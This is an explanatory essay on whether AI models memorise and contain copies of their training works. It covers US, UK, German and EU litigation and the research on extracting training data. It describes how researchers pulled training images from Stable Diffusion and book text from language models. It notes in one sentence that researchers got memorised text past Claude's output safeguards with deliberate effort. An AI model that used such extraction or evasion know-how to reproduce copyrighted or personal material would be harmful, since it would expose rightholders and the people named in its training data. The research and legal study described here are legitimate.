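The finding does not hold for every book Llama was trained on. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to making a general claim that Llama cannot reproduce its training books, in testimony that Meta cited in an April 2025 filing. He said that language models generally cannot repeat "the whole novel or even a chapter or even a paragraph probably", although they might manage a famous quotation that appears thousands of times in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B had already been available since July 2024, and Cooper and colleagues used it to generate an entire *Harry Potter* novel from the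 start of its first line.

Chhabria's finding was what Davis called an adjudicative fact, because it concerned particular books by the plaintiffs. A claim about what language models can reproduce in general is a legislative fact, and this evidence could not support one. Even a perfect test of the thirteen plaintiffs' books would not have shown whether the model could reproduce J. K. Rowling's. Chhabria wrote that courts "can't decide cases based on general understandings", and noted that his ruling bound only these thirteen authors because the case was not yet a class action.

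If J.K. Rowling had been a plaintiff, Meta could not have won the point by arguing that Llama reproduced no more than 50 words of her books, because Llama 3.1 70B can produce a coherent block of *Harry Potter*. Chhabria wrote that if Llama could generate significant portions of the plaintiffs' books, it would threaten the market for them. In a footnote he added that the Google Books snippets were scattered, and that the appeals court would have seen "a very different question" if users could assemble them into a coherent block. Rowling would still have had to answer Meta's argument that few people would run a model with 70 billion parameters to read a novel sold in every bookshop.

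Claimants make the opposite mistake when they rely on other people's extraction results. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a paper in which researchers got ChatGPT to output an alphabetical list of American states. That result is no evidence that ChatGPT memorised a particular plaintiff's book.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: assuming that the model memorised the books

Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup of the same court decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors had sued over the training of Claude. They argued that the trained models kept compressed copies of their books and could reproduce them almost word for word. Alsup assumed this was true for the purposes of his ruling and still held that the training was fair use.

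This makes *Bartz* harder to undermine with new research on memorisation. Ahmed and colleagues later recovered nearly all of several books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this only showed that a Claude model could do what Alsup had already assumed. A similar result for one of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books would have contradicted a fact Chhabria relied on.

Alsup did rely on a fact about outputs. The authors suing Anthropic had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies, and the company had placed software between the model and users to prevent this. Alsup noted that the case would be different if users had seen infringing text. With deliberate effort, Ahmed and colleagues got such text past Claude's safeguards, but only for certain books. An author of one of those books might therefore be able to bring such a case.

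*Bartz* does not establish that Claude contains copies of the books, either. Alsup assumed this for the sake of argument without finding it to be true, and Anthropic had no reason to contest it once it could win without doing so. The assumption will probably never be tested in that lawsuit, because Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle, after Alsup ruled against it on the pirated books it had kept in a permanent library.

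The two judges disagreed more sharply about the market than about memorisation. Alsup compared competition from AI-written books to competition from schoolchildren who have been taught to write well. Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

### Whether the weights themselves are a copy

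Neither ruling decided whether a trained model is a copy of the works it memorised. Some claimants had argued more broadly that a model is a derivative work (a new version or adaptation) of everything in its training data. Chhabria dismissed this theory in an earlier ruling in the *Kadrey* case. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, he called it nonsensical because nobody could regard a model made of abstract mathematical relationships as an adaptation of the authors' text.

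That was a correct answer to the claim that Llama is an adaptation of every book it was trained on. It is too broad as a general description of models, since such relationships can encode a whole novel. The plaintiffs' claim covered all the books, so the judge had no reason to ask about particular ones.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists made a similar claim about the image model Stable Diffusion. Judge William Orrick dismissed it in October 2023, but let the artists amend their complaint and told them to clarify what they meant by compressed copies. They added detail, including research on extraction and the boast by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, about compression. In August 2024 Orrick let the claim proceed. He reasoned that works could be present in the model as mathematical representations, and that this difference in form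 did not bar the claim at that stage.

At the pleading stage, a judge asks only whether the claimants would have a case if the facts they allege were true. Orrick therefore accepted that a model could be an infringing copy under the law without finding that Stable Diffusion was one. The court would need later evidence to decide whether it contains these artists' pictures.

The US Copyright Office said in the pre-publication version of its report on AI training, issued in May 2025, that a model's weights may involve the right of reproduction if the model has memorised a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. A company that copies such weights could then infringe even if it had no part in the training, unless it had a defence such as fair use.

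This conditional answer fits the experiments better than a rule that all models are copies or that none are. Under it, Llama 3.1 70B could be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Books between these extremes are harder to classify, and it is also hard to decide whether memorised text counts as a copy in law. The report gives only an agency's view, which judges are free to reject.

### The position in late 2026

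When Lemley and Cooper surveyed the American cases in 2026, courts had "not yet confronted" whether a model is a copy. Courts had mainly rejected broad theories, such as the claim that every model is a derivative work of its training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California court also dismissed the claim that every output of such a model is a derivative work. Claims about particular outputs have had more success. In 2025 a New York court declined to dismiss The New York Times's claim that text generated by OpenAI's and Microsoft's models was substantially similar to its articles.

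The Times's lawsuit, which began in December 2023, may produce the next important ruling. The newspaper attached to its complaint a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles, which is much more specific evidence of memorisation than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs presented. Other news publishers have joined the litigation, and together they assert rights in 10.8 million works, but examples from a hundred articles cannot show what a model memorised from the rest.

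Both sides have asked the court to rule on fair use before trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the judge had still not decided as of November 2, 2026. OpenAI had just published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs. In one, CCIA, the trade association that had opposed California's privacy bill, argued that developers copy works to analyse them, not for people to consume. This argument concerns why developers copy, and could be true even if a model had memorised thousands of articles.

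The federal government also supports the defendants. It told the court that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argued that the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. Text that a chatbot has just fetched is not evidence of what its weights contain, so a court would need to separate it from memorised text.

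Several of the briefs argue against market dilution, the theory that Chhabria thought the *Kadrey* plaintiffs should have argued. He had suggested that news was especially vulnerable to it, because readers of a news article mostly want accurate information about an event and care less about who wrote it. The Times could therefore win on market harm without proving that GPT-4 contains its articles, or lose on fair use even if GPT-4 does contain them. Either way, the judge might again not decide whether the model is a copy.

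AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* describes a second phase of the case, still under way in April 2026, about whether Meta, while downloading the authors' books with file-sharing software, also distributed them to other people. This phase does not concern what Llama memorised.

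## Getty Images v Stability AI: a model found to store no images

American judges have so far avoided deciding whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on, but the High Court in London has ruled on a version of that question. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, sued Stability AI in January 2023 over its image model, Stable Diffusion. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them and never had.

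Getty originally accused Stability of copying millions of its pictures to train the model, and Stability accepted that the training data included at least some images from Getty's websites. But Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it dropped this claim shortly before closing arguments. It also dropped a claim that some of the model's outputs infringed its copyright, because Stability had blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples. Apart from a dispute about trade marks, that left a claim of secondary infringement.

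### Why the case turned on two words

In UK law, making an unlicensed copy is primary infringement. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company commits secondary infringement if it imports or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Section 27 treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, so a trader can't escape the law by printing pirated books abroad and importing them.

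Getty applied this rule to Stable Diffusion's weights, which people in the UK had downloaded. Making the weights had involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have been infringement if done in the UK. Getty concluded that the weights were an infringing copy, whatever they contained.

Smith first had to decide whether something intangible, like downloaded model weights, can be an "article". Stability argued that the word covers only physical objects. She disagreed, because the Act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and she thought this was broad enough to cover cloud storage, which didn't exist in 1988.

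Getty lost on the other term. Smith reasoned that "copy" in "infringing copy" means what it does elsewhere in the Act, a reproduction of the work in some material form. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which the judge ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy, but only for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's copyright material. Smith took this to mean that an article must contain a copy at some point, however briefly.

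She then applied this test to the model. In paragraph 600 she accepted that exposure to Getty's photographs during training had altered the weights, but held that the weights had never contained or stored a copy. They were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". The copies that Stability made on its servers for training did not make the model a copy.

This reasoning includes one claim about the technology, that the weights never contained a copy. The rest is interpretation of the statute. If the weights had contained a copy of even one Getty photograph, the same reasoning would seem to make the model an infringing copy of that photograph.

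### A premise that neither side disputed

Smith recorded several times that Getty did not claim that the model was a copy of its photographs or stored copies of them. She called it "common ground" that the weights do not store the visual information in the works, and noted that there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of the works.

The judgment does not explain why Getty conceded this, but Getty's legal theory had the advantage that, if correct, it covered every Getty photograph in the training data at once. An argument from memorisation would have needed proof for each picture and might have succeeded for only a few.

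Most of the evidence about storage came from the two sides' technical experts, who largely agreed. Stability's expert, Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with a model file of 3.44 gigabytes and concluded that the weights could not store all the training images. That is correct, but the model file could hold roughly 90,000 images of average size if it held nothing else, since the dataset listed 5.85 billion images and they average about 38 kilobytes each.

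The experts agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images". They also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on, and that a network can use some of its weights to memorise individual images while the rest represent general patterns. In her judgment, Smith made the broader statement that "the model itself does not store training data", and described it as agreed by the experts. The experts' wording allows for a model that has memorised a few hundred pictures, a possibility that is harder to reconcile with Smith's statement.

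The court also saw plenty of evidence that Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermark, often distorted, on new images. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because of this. The watermarks show that the weights encoded something specific from Getty's pictures, but they don't show that the model memorised any one photograph. The experts explained that a model probably learns a watermark from many different images that carry it. If the mark had appeared on only one picture, repeated many times in the training data, the model would have memorised the whole picture.

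An internal email from February 2023 was more relevant to memorisation. A Stability employee wrote that the company could not release any of the models it had in development, partly because of problems with "replicating logos, copyrighted artworks". Smith cited the email, which does not mention any Getty photograph, as evidence of what Stability knew about its training data.

The outputs that Getty had complained about might have been more informative, but the court never ruled on them. Blocking the prompts had suppressed these outputs without changing the model's weights. In a further ruling on December 16, 2025, also called *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith required the court's order to record that Getty had fought its claims about the outputs up to closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that no one could later suggest the court had decided them.

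The court gave a considered ruling on what "infringing copy" means, but it applied that meaning to a description of the technology that both sides accepted. The judgment is therefore weak authority on what image models contain.

### Getting training images out of Stable Diffusion

The experts' joint statement cited *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which they called the Carlini study. The researchers had recovered training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion more than two years before the trial.

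Their method relies on how such models work. During training, a program mixes each image with random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from 1, which leaves the image clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The model learns to predict the noise so that software can remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, even with the same prompt, so if a prompt keeps producing almost the same picture, the model has probably memorised that picture.

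The researchers picked the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used their captions as prompts. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in total, and looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They compared these pictures with the training images. They counted 94 as copies by a strict measure of pixel distance and found 15 more by eye, for a total of 109.

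That is about one in 3,200 of the images they tried, which were the ones most likely to work. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although this partly reflects the choice of captions. The researchers also tried the 10,000 images least like the others in the training data and extracted none. Duplication is not always necessary, however. They extracted three images from Imagen, a larger Google model, that appeared only once in its training data.

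At the average file size in Brox's dataset, 109 images would take up about four megabytes, or roughly a thousandth of the model file. His calculation and the extraction results are therefore both consistent with a model that learned mostly general patterns and also memorised a few pictures. Nasr and colleagues wrote in a footnote that technical and legal experts were still debating whether memorisation of this kind means that a model "contains" its training data.

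Even if Getty had relied on this study, it would have had trouble using it, because the researchers tested the wrong version of the model for its copyright claim. A university research group in Munich had published the weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4, and Smith found that Stability was not legally responsible for that release. Stability offered those versions through its own online services, but the weights stayed on servers abroad, so nobody imported them. The copyright claim depended on later versions that Stability itself had released for download, mainly Stable Diffusion 2 and XL.

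Researchers have found less evidence of memorisation in these later models. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 71 exact copies from version 1 but only four from version 2, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Template copies, which reproduce the fixed parts of a training image while other parts vary, fell less sharply, from 45 to 21. This suggests removing duplicates prevents most exact copying but is less effective against partial copying.

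Hardly anyone has published confirmed examples of memorisation in Stable Diffusion XL. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) had to create memorisation in XL in order to study it, by training the model further on 51 pairs of images and captions. XL may memorise very little, or too few people may have looked. Other image generators also memorise. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes template copies extracted from version 4 of Midjourney, a commercial service, and from DeepFloyd IF. The Stability email about replicated artworks had named DeepFloyd as one of the models with problems.

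### Getty's photographs and everyone else's

No evidence contradicts the finding that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of the particular photographs in the case. The finding is very probably right for most of Getty's catalogue too, because researchers have rarely managed to extract an image. But nobody has tested the catalogue, and some of its photographs are more likely to have been stored than others. When hundreds of websites license the same news photograph, each can add another copy to the training data. Removing Getty's own web pages from the data would not remove those copies. In an internal chat from March 2023, a Stability employee blamed a leftover Getty watermark on people copying Getty's images to Pinterest.

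The finding is wrong if it is meant to cover every image. Version 1.4 can reproduce the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz described earlier, and version 2 can reproduce at least a few others. The finding would be true if storing an image meant keeping a file of its pixels, but the Act refers to reproduction "in any material form". Because of Getty's concession, Smith did not have to decide whether an image encoded in weights meets that definition. Later the same month, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies under German law.

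### The appeal

In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the issue "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers might disagree. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a key question is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Getty argues that it does not have to (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*).

Getty's best support is the wording of section 27, which concerns how an article was made and does not mention what it contains afterwards. In the High Court, Getty also quoted a line from *Sony v Ball* that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". It warned that a company could otherwise avoid UK copyright law by copying abroad and importing the result.

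Stability replied that an infringing copy must first be a copy. It accepted that a copy lasting only a moment is enough, as in *Sony v Ball*, but said the chip in that case had at least held Sony's material, whereas Stability's model had never held Getty's. It called Getty's reading "exorbitant". The reading could certainly apply very broadly. For example, if a student wrote an essay from an illegally photocopied textbook, the essay might be an infringing copy even if it repeated none of the book's sentences. Getty would presumably answer that copying is part of making a model in a way that it is not part of writing an essay. It had stressed in the High Court that the copying of the photographs coincided with the making of the model.

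A win for Getty would have large consequences, because Smith also made findings in case her interpretation was wrong. She found that downloading the weights counted as importing them, that there had been many UK downloads, perhaps millions, and that Stability knew its training data came from the internet without the copyright owners' consent. Online services that run the model on servers abroad would still not be liable.

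The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of November 9, 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing that same week. The court had published no ruling by early December.

Neither result would test whether Stable Diffusion stores images. If Getty wins, even a model that had memorised nothing could be an infringing copy, so the contents of the weights would be irrelevant to this kind of claim. If Stability wins, the court will have applied the law to a fact that the parties agreed on, and appeal courts are in any case reluctant to reopen findings of fact. A photographer whose picture Stable Diffusion 2 can reproduce could then accept all of Smith's interpretation of the Act, including her view that downloaded weights can be an "article", and offer the evidence of memorisation that Getty did not.

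## GEMA v OpenAI: a court that treated memorised lyrics as copies

On November 11, 2025, a week after the Getty ruling, Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) held that two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics and, unlike Getty, had offered evidence of memorisation. The court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by reproducing the lyrics in its models and again by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

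### Nine songs and a few plain questions

The songs include the pop hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI did not dispute that all nine lyrics were in the training data, according to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The judgment also records that OpenAI ran its models on servers in several European countries, including Germany, so if the models were copies, some of those copies were in Germany regardless of where OpenAI had trained them.

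GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT the title of each song and asked for the lyrics, and then for the chorus and the first two verses. They used the ordinary chatbot with GPT-4, and customised versions built on GPT-4o that they had told to act as an expert on song lyrics. They switched off web search in the customised versions, and the judgment records that ChatGPT did not search the web for any of these answers.

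ChatGPT returned altered versions of the lyrics. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, called the results "decidedly underwhelming" on his blog, TechnoLlama. He counted 25 consecutive words from the song "36 Grad", just over 70 words from "Über den Wolken" and as few as 15 from some of the others, with invented text mixed in.

### OpenAI's account of its models

OpenAI made much the same argument to the court as it had made to the US Copyright Office in 2023. It said that its models do not store or copy specific training data, and that their parameters reflect the relationships and patterns they learned among all the tokens in the dataset. The models use these patterns to generate statistically likely sequences. OpenAI added that a model is not a database, and that the probabilities don't exist in it until a user types a prompt.

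That last point is true but doesn't help OpenAI much, because the weights already determine the probabilities for any given prompt, much as a DVD already contains a film before anyone plays it.

GEMA replied that the model always gives the same probabilities for the same input, and that any variation comes from a later step in which software picks a token at random. It argued that the models contained the complete, unaltered lyrics and that this random step caused the mistakes in ChatGPT's versions. OpenAI denied that its technology had a separate step of this kind.

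OpenAI also said that it could not completely prevent its models from generating training data, because nobody can undo training, and that current research offers no way to make a model "unlearn" a particular text. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the models hold no specific training data, because if the weights encoded nothing particular to "Atemlos", there would be nothing to remove.

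### From matching words to a copy in the model

The court first had to decide whether the models had memorised the lyrics. GEMA could not inspect the weights, and argued that everything relevant happened inside OpenAI's systems. The court compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts and found the comparison sufficient proof of memorisation.

The court turned to computer-science literature to explain why the models' output matched the lyrics. According to an English summary and partial translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges noted that researchers recognise memorisation as a real phenomenon, in which models take some training data into their parameters as well as extracting information from it. The literature showed that language models can memorise text, and GEMA's tests showed that these models had memorised the nine songs. This reasoning was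 sound because the general claim was modest and well supported, and the court did not use it to fill a gap in the evidence about the songs.

The judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that a model had never seen a song but could still guess every second word correctly, which is generous. Its chance of getting 25 words in a row right would be

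0.5²⁵ ≈ 0.00000003, or about one in 34 million.

The chance for 15 words is about one in 33,000. OpenAI complained that GEMA had tried its prompts several times, but that is far fewer than 33,000 tries, and chance would have to explain all nine songs. The prompts did reveal some of the lyrics, because some titles, such as "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", are also the opening words of the chorus, but they did not contain the lines that follow.

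German law, following an EU directive, gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". A work is reproduced only if it is fixed in something physical and people can perceive it, if necessary with technical aids. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, even if nobody could point to a separate block of data for each song, and that people could perceive them through ChatGPT's interface.

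This reasoning let the judges leave open how memorisation works in detail. In Taylor Wessing's translation, it was irrelevant whether one spoke of storing the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, of a model reflecting learned patterns. The decisive fact was that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model". OpenAI would therefore lose even if its description were entirely correct. New discoveries about how models encode text would not easily undermine the ruling, because it depends on what the model outputs and on there being no other plausible source for that output.

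### Why the mining exception did not help

OpenAI's main defence was the text and data mining exception, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by automated means, unless the rightholder has opted out. EU law defines this mining as analysis that generates information, including "patterns, trends and correlations".

The court accepted that the exception applies to language models in general. It divided their development into three phases:

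- Developers collect works and convert them into a machine-readable collection. The exception covers these copies.
- Developers train the model on the collection. Extracting patterns from a text does not infringe copyright at all, but memorising the text creates a new copy, which the exception does not cover.
- People use the finished model, and its answers may contain further copies. These have nothing to do with mining.

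The copies inside the models fell outside the exception because they went beyond analysis. A model doesn't need to retain the words of "Männer" to learn how German lyricists use rhyme. The court said a more innovation-friendly reading of the exception "is prohibited in view of the clear wording" (quoted in Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the answers. It accepted that a user who provokes an infringing answer can become responsible for it, but found that asking for a song's chorus is not provocation. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages yet to be determined. Each breach of the ban can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing garbled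 lyrics to them.

### The argument that an encoded work is a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann had made the most developed case for this result in 2024, under American law. They argued that weights saved on a disk are a fixed object, and so meet the American definition of a copy if software can reconstruct a substantial part of a song from them almost exactly.

Cooper and Grimmelmann then answer the objection that the user causes the copying. They argue that memorisation happens in training, before there is any user, and that a model can recite a text because it has already memorised it. They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies any film equally well because the user supplies the film. A model is much better at reproducing some works than others because of its training.

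The argument also applies easily in the EU, where the right of reproduction is at least as broad. Courts have already applied that right to digitisation, compression and thumbnail images. It matters little that OpenAI did not want to store the lyrics. In an opinion in another EU case, an Advocate General, a legal adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, observed that incidental copies are still copies. The IPKat, an intellectual property blog, called this a useful pointer for the debate over memorisation.

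The ruling on the mining exception is also well supported. EU law lets people keep copies made for mining only as long as the mining requires. A developer that deletes its training collection when it has finished still can't delete a memorised song from the weights it sells access to.

The German law professor Förster (2026) noted in slides from April, citing an article by Hofmann, that some legal scholars agree with the court that the model contained a reproduction.

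### Objections to the facts

OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's answers could not prove that the lyrics were fixed in the models, because the answers varied. But ChatGPT chooses tokens with some randomness, so some variation is normal even for memorised text.

The objection based on the short matches is stronger. These matches show that the models had memorised parts of the songs, but according to Taylor Wessing's translation, the court found that the models had incorporated the lyrics "in their entirety". Fifteen correct words followed by invented ones are poor evidence for that. GEMA's explanation is that the model also contained the rest and the random step spoiled the output. That is possible, but a model that had memorised only the chorus would produce much the same answer. The error may make little difference to the result, because the order bans reproducing the lyrics in whole or in part.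 But copyright protects a part only if it is original enough, and an appeal court could doubt that some of the shortest passages are.

According to the judgment, researchers can identify memorised output from a model's probabilities, and OpenAI's programming interface can supply them. These probabilities would have been better evidence because they could have shown whether the models had memorised a whole verse, even if the chatbot garbled it in a particular response.

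Evidence that ChatGPT had found the lyrics online would be more damaging to the finding that the models contained copies. Many chatbots now fetch web pages and build answers from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If ChatGPT had done this, the matches would not be evidence of what the weights contained, and the finding would lose its basis. OpenAI might still be liable for the answers, since a chatbot that displays protected lyrics reproduces them regardless of where it got them.

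This is unlikely to happen in the appeal. The judgment records as fact that the answers were produced without web search, and the mistakes in them support this. A chatbot working from a lyrics website would have had the correct words available and been less likely to invent any.

### Objections to the law

Guadamuz accepts more of the ruling than its critics usually do. He agrees that a reproduction inside a model can infringe copyright, and calls the court's clarity on this useful. But he dislikes the word "storage", and points out that the law gives authors an exclusive right over reproduction and none over memorisation. He would draw the line at outputs, which he regards as the only evidence of whether memorisation took place. (He later co-wrote Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study of another AI copyright case that Google, the defendant,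 funded.)

Outputs are usually the only evidence outsiders can get, but they are not necessarily the only infringement. A company that kept scans of nine songbooks on its server and never showed them to anyone would still have copied them, even if that were hard to prove.

Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court treated incidental memorisation, and the temporary copies that training requires, as infringing reproductions. He thinks this stretches "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope and undermines the purpose of the mining exception. His objection is weaker for memorisation than for the temporary copies. EU law excuses some copies that are transient or incidental to a technical process, but only if they are temporary, and a memorised lyric lasts as long as the model does.

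The point about the exception's purpose is harder to answer, because EU legislators wanted to encourage automated analysis and developers of large models can't reliably prevent all memorisation. Guadamuz reads the court as holding that the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works if current technology can't prevent memorisation. He objects that memorisation doesn't always occur, and that such a rule makes the exception conditional on a technical safeguard the directive never mentions.

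Read that way, the ruling goes too far. Most works leave no recoverable trace in a model, so the fact that GPT-4 memorised "Atemlos" is no reason to deny the exception for an obscure novel in the same training data. The narrower reading, that the exception fails only for works the model did memorise, avoids this problem, but developers can't know in advance which works those will be. GEMA answered that OpenAI could remove duplicates from its training data more effectively or buy licences. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, as the experiments on image models suggest, but doesn't eliminate it.

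The passages that ChatGPT reproduced correctly might well count as copies even under the narrower test that Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt, because asking for a song by its title is about the simplest way to extract its lyrics.

### If later models stop reciting the songs

When Guadamuz asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Über den Wolken" after the ruling, it refused because the song was copyrighted. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, more than six months before the judgment, and introduced GPT-5 in August.

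None of this undermines the findings about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which concern what those models did at the time. GEMA can still claim damages for past copying. Under German law, an infringer usually can't avoid an injunction just by stopping, because past infringement creates a presumption that it will happen again.

The court's method of comparing a song with the chatbot's answer to a simple question doesn't work on newer models that refuse to answer. The songs may still be in the weights, but GEMA might need a method like Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning to prove it, and OpenAI would argue that GEMA had provoked the result. That argument could succeed on liability for outputs. It should matter less to the question of what the model contains, because a song that takes effort to extract still comes from the model, unless the prompts or the fine-tuning data supplied it.

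A company that suppresses outputs well makes claims like GEMA's harder to prove, even if it removes no copies from the model's weights. Authors may therefore have a right against those copies that they can enforce only if the developer suppresses outputs poorly or a court orders access to the model.

### GEMA v Suno

The same chamber also heard GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from a written description. This case concerned compositions, and on July 31, 2026, the chamber again largely accepted GEMA's demand for a ban on copying. The judgment, LG München I (2026), prohibits Suno from reproducing five musical works and the chorus of a sixth, in whole or in part, without GEMA's consent.

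The ban expressly includes copying them in the United States to train a model that generates music. This goes further than the order against OpenAI, which covered copies in models and in outputs. A ban on copying for training does not, on its face, depend on whether the trained model memorised anything. It also covers training abroad, which was the obstacle that led Getty to drop its main claim in London. American courts may disagree with a German ban on copying in the United States, particularly if they hold that the same training is fair use.

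### The appeal and the EU's highest court

OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court (case number 6 U 3662/25 e), and the published judgment lists no date for the appeal decision. Until that court rules, GEMA can enforce the bans provisionally if it deposits €200,000 as security for each.

The first court saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the directives. It thought the Court's existing case law left no doubt about reproduction, and the mining exception clearly did not apply. Meese reports that the first court also expected the Court of Justice to clarify these questions in a case from Hungary, *Like Company v Google*, the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, a publisher of news websites, complained that Google had used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers.

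That clarification may not come. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that the two questions about training are hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He added that the right Like Company relies on covers only the online use of press publications, and that training is not an online use.

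Szpunar discussed training anyway, to assist the Court, but warned that on the hypothetical questions he would "sometimes express a provisional view only" and might refine it in later cases. That warning applies to this whole part of the opinion. Under a heading stating that the use of protected works for training "involves acts of reproduction", he first discussed the stages before and during training, then "The trained model in itself" in a separate passage. He therefore treated the finished model as a separate question, as the Munich court had. The passage's position under that heading does not mean that every trained model is a copy of its training data.

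His advice on the mining exception is clearer. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), reports his view that the exception generally permits the use of protected works for training. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains two limits. Developers need lawful access, so they may not take works from obvious pirate sites, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs.

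The Munich court limited the exception to preparing the training collection, which is hard to reconcile with a general permission to train. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because "generally" allows memorised works to be treated differently. But if the exception covered copies in the weights, the outcome of *GEMA v OpenAI* would depend on whether GEMA had opted out effectively. GEMA had posted a notice on its website, but OpenAI said it had collected each of the nine lyrics from pages where robots.txt, the file that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid, did not block the relevant crawler.

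An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged caution in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. It called the Hungarian court's reference "factually murky" and warned that a rash decision about an ambiguously described technology could push Europe towards an economy of licences without solving the problem of paying creators fairly. Another commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, described the link between the training question and the facts of the case as "spurious at best".

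They are right about the record. Gemini presumably fetched Like Company's articles from the web to answer users' questions, so its answers are not evidence of what its weights contain. The Munich case is much better suited to the question of whether a trained model can be a copy. Both sides accept that the lyrics were in the training data, and ChatGPT produced parts of them without searching the web. The Munich Higher Regional Court could itself refer that question to the Court of Justice.

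## The Hamburg regulator's view that language models store no personal data

The question the Munich court answered about song lyrics also arises for people's names, addresses and birthdays. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If a model's weights contain such data, anyone who stores or shares the model needs a legal basis. The people concerned may also be able to demand access, corrections or erasure.

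In July 2024 the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, known by its German initials HmbBfDI, concluded that the weights contain no personal data. Its discussion paper, HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, was meant to guide companies and public bodies and to stimulate debate, and it bound nobody. But Meta has an office in Hamburg, which makes the authority its local supervisor in Germany. The authority put forward three theses:

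- Storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, because the model contains none. A chatbot built on the model may still process personal data, especially in its answers.
- People cannot use their rights of access, correction and erasure against the model itself. They can use them against the text that goes into a chatbot and the text that comes out.
- Developers must obey the GDPR when they train a model on personal data, but if they break it, others may still lawfully use the model.

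The second and third theses depend on the first. If the weights hold no personal data, they contain nothing to correct, and a company that runs an unlawfully trained model does not continue the developer's breach.

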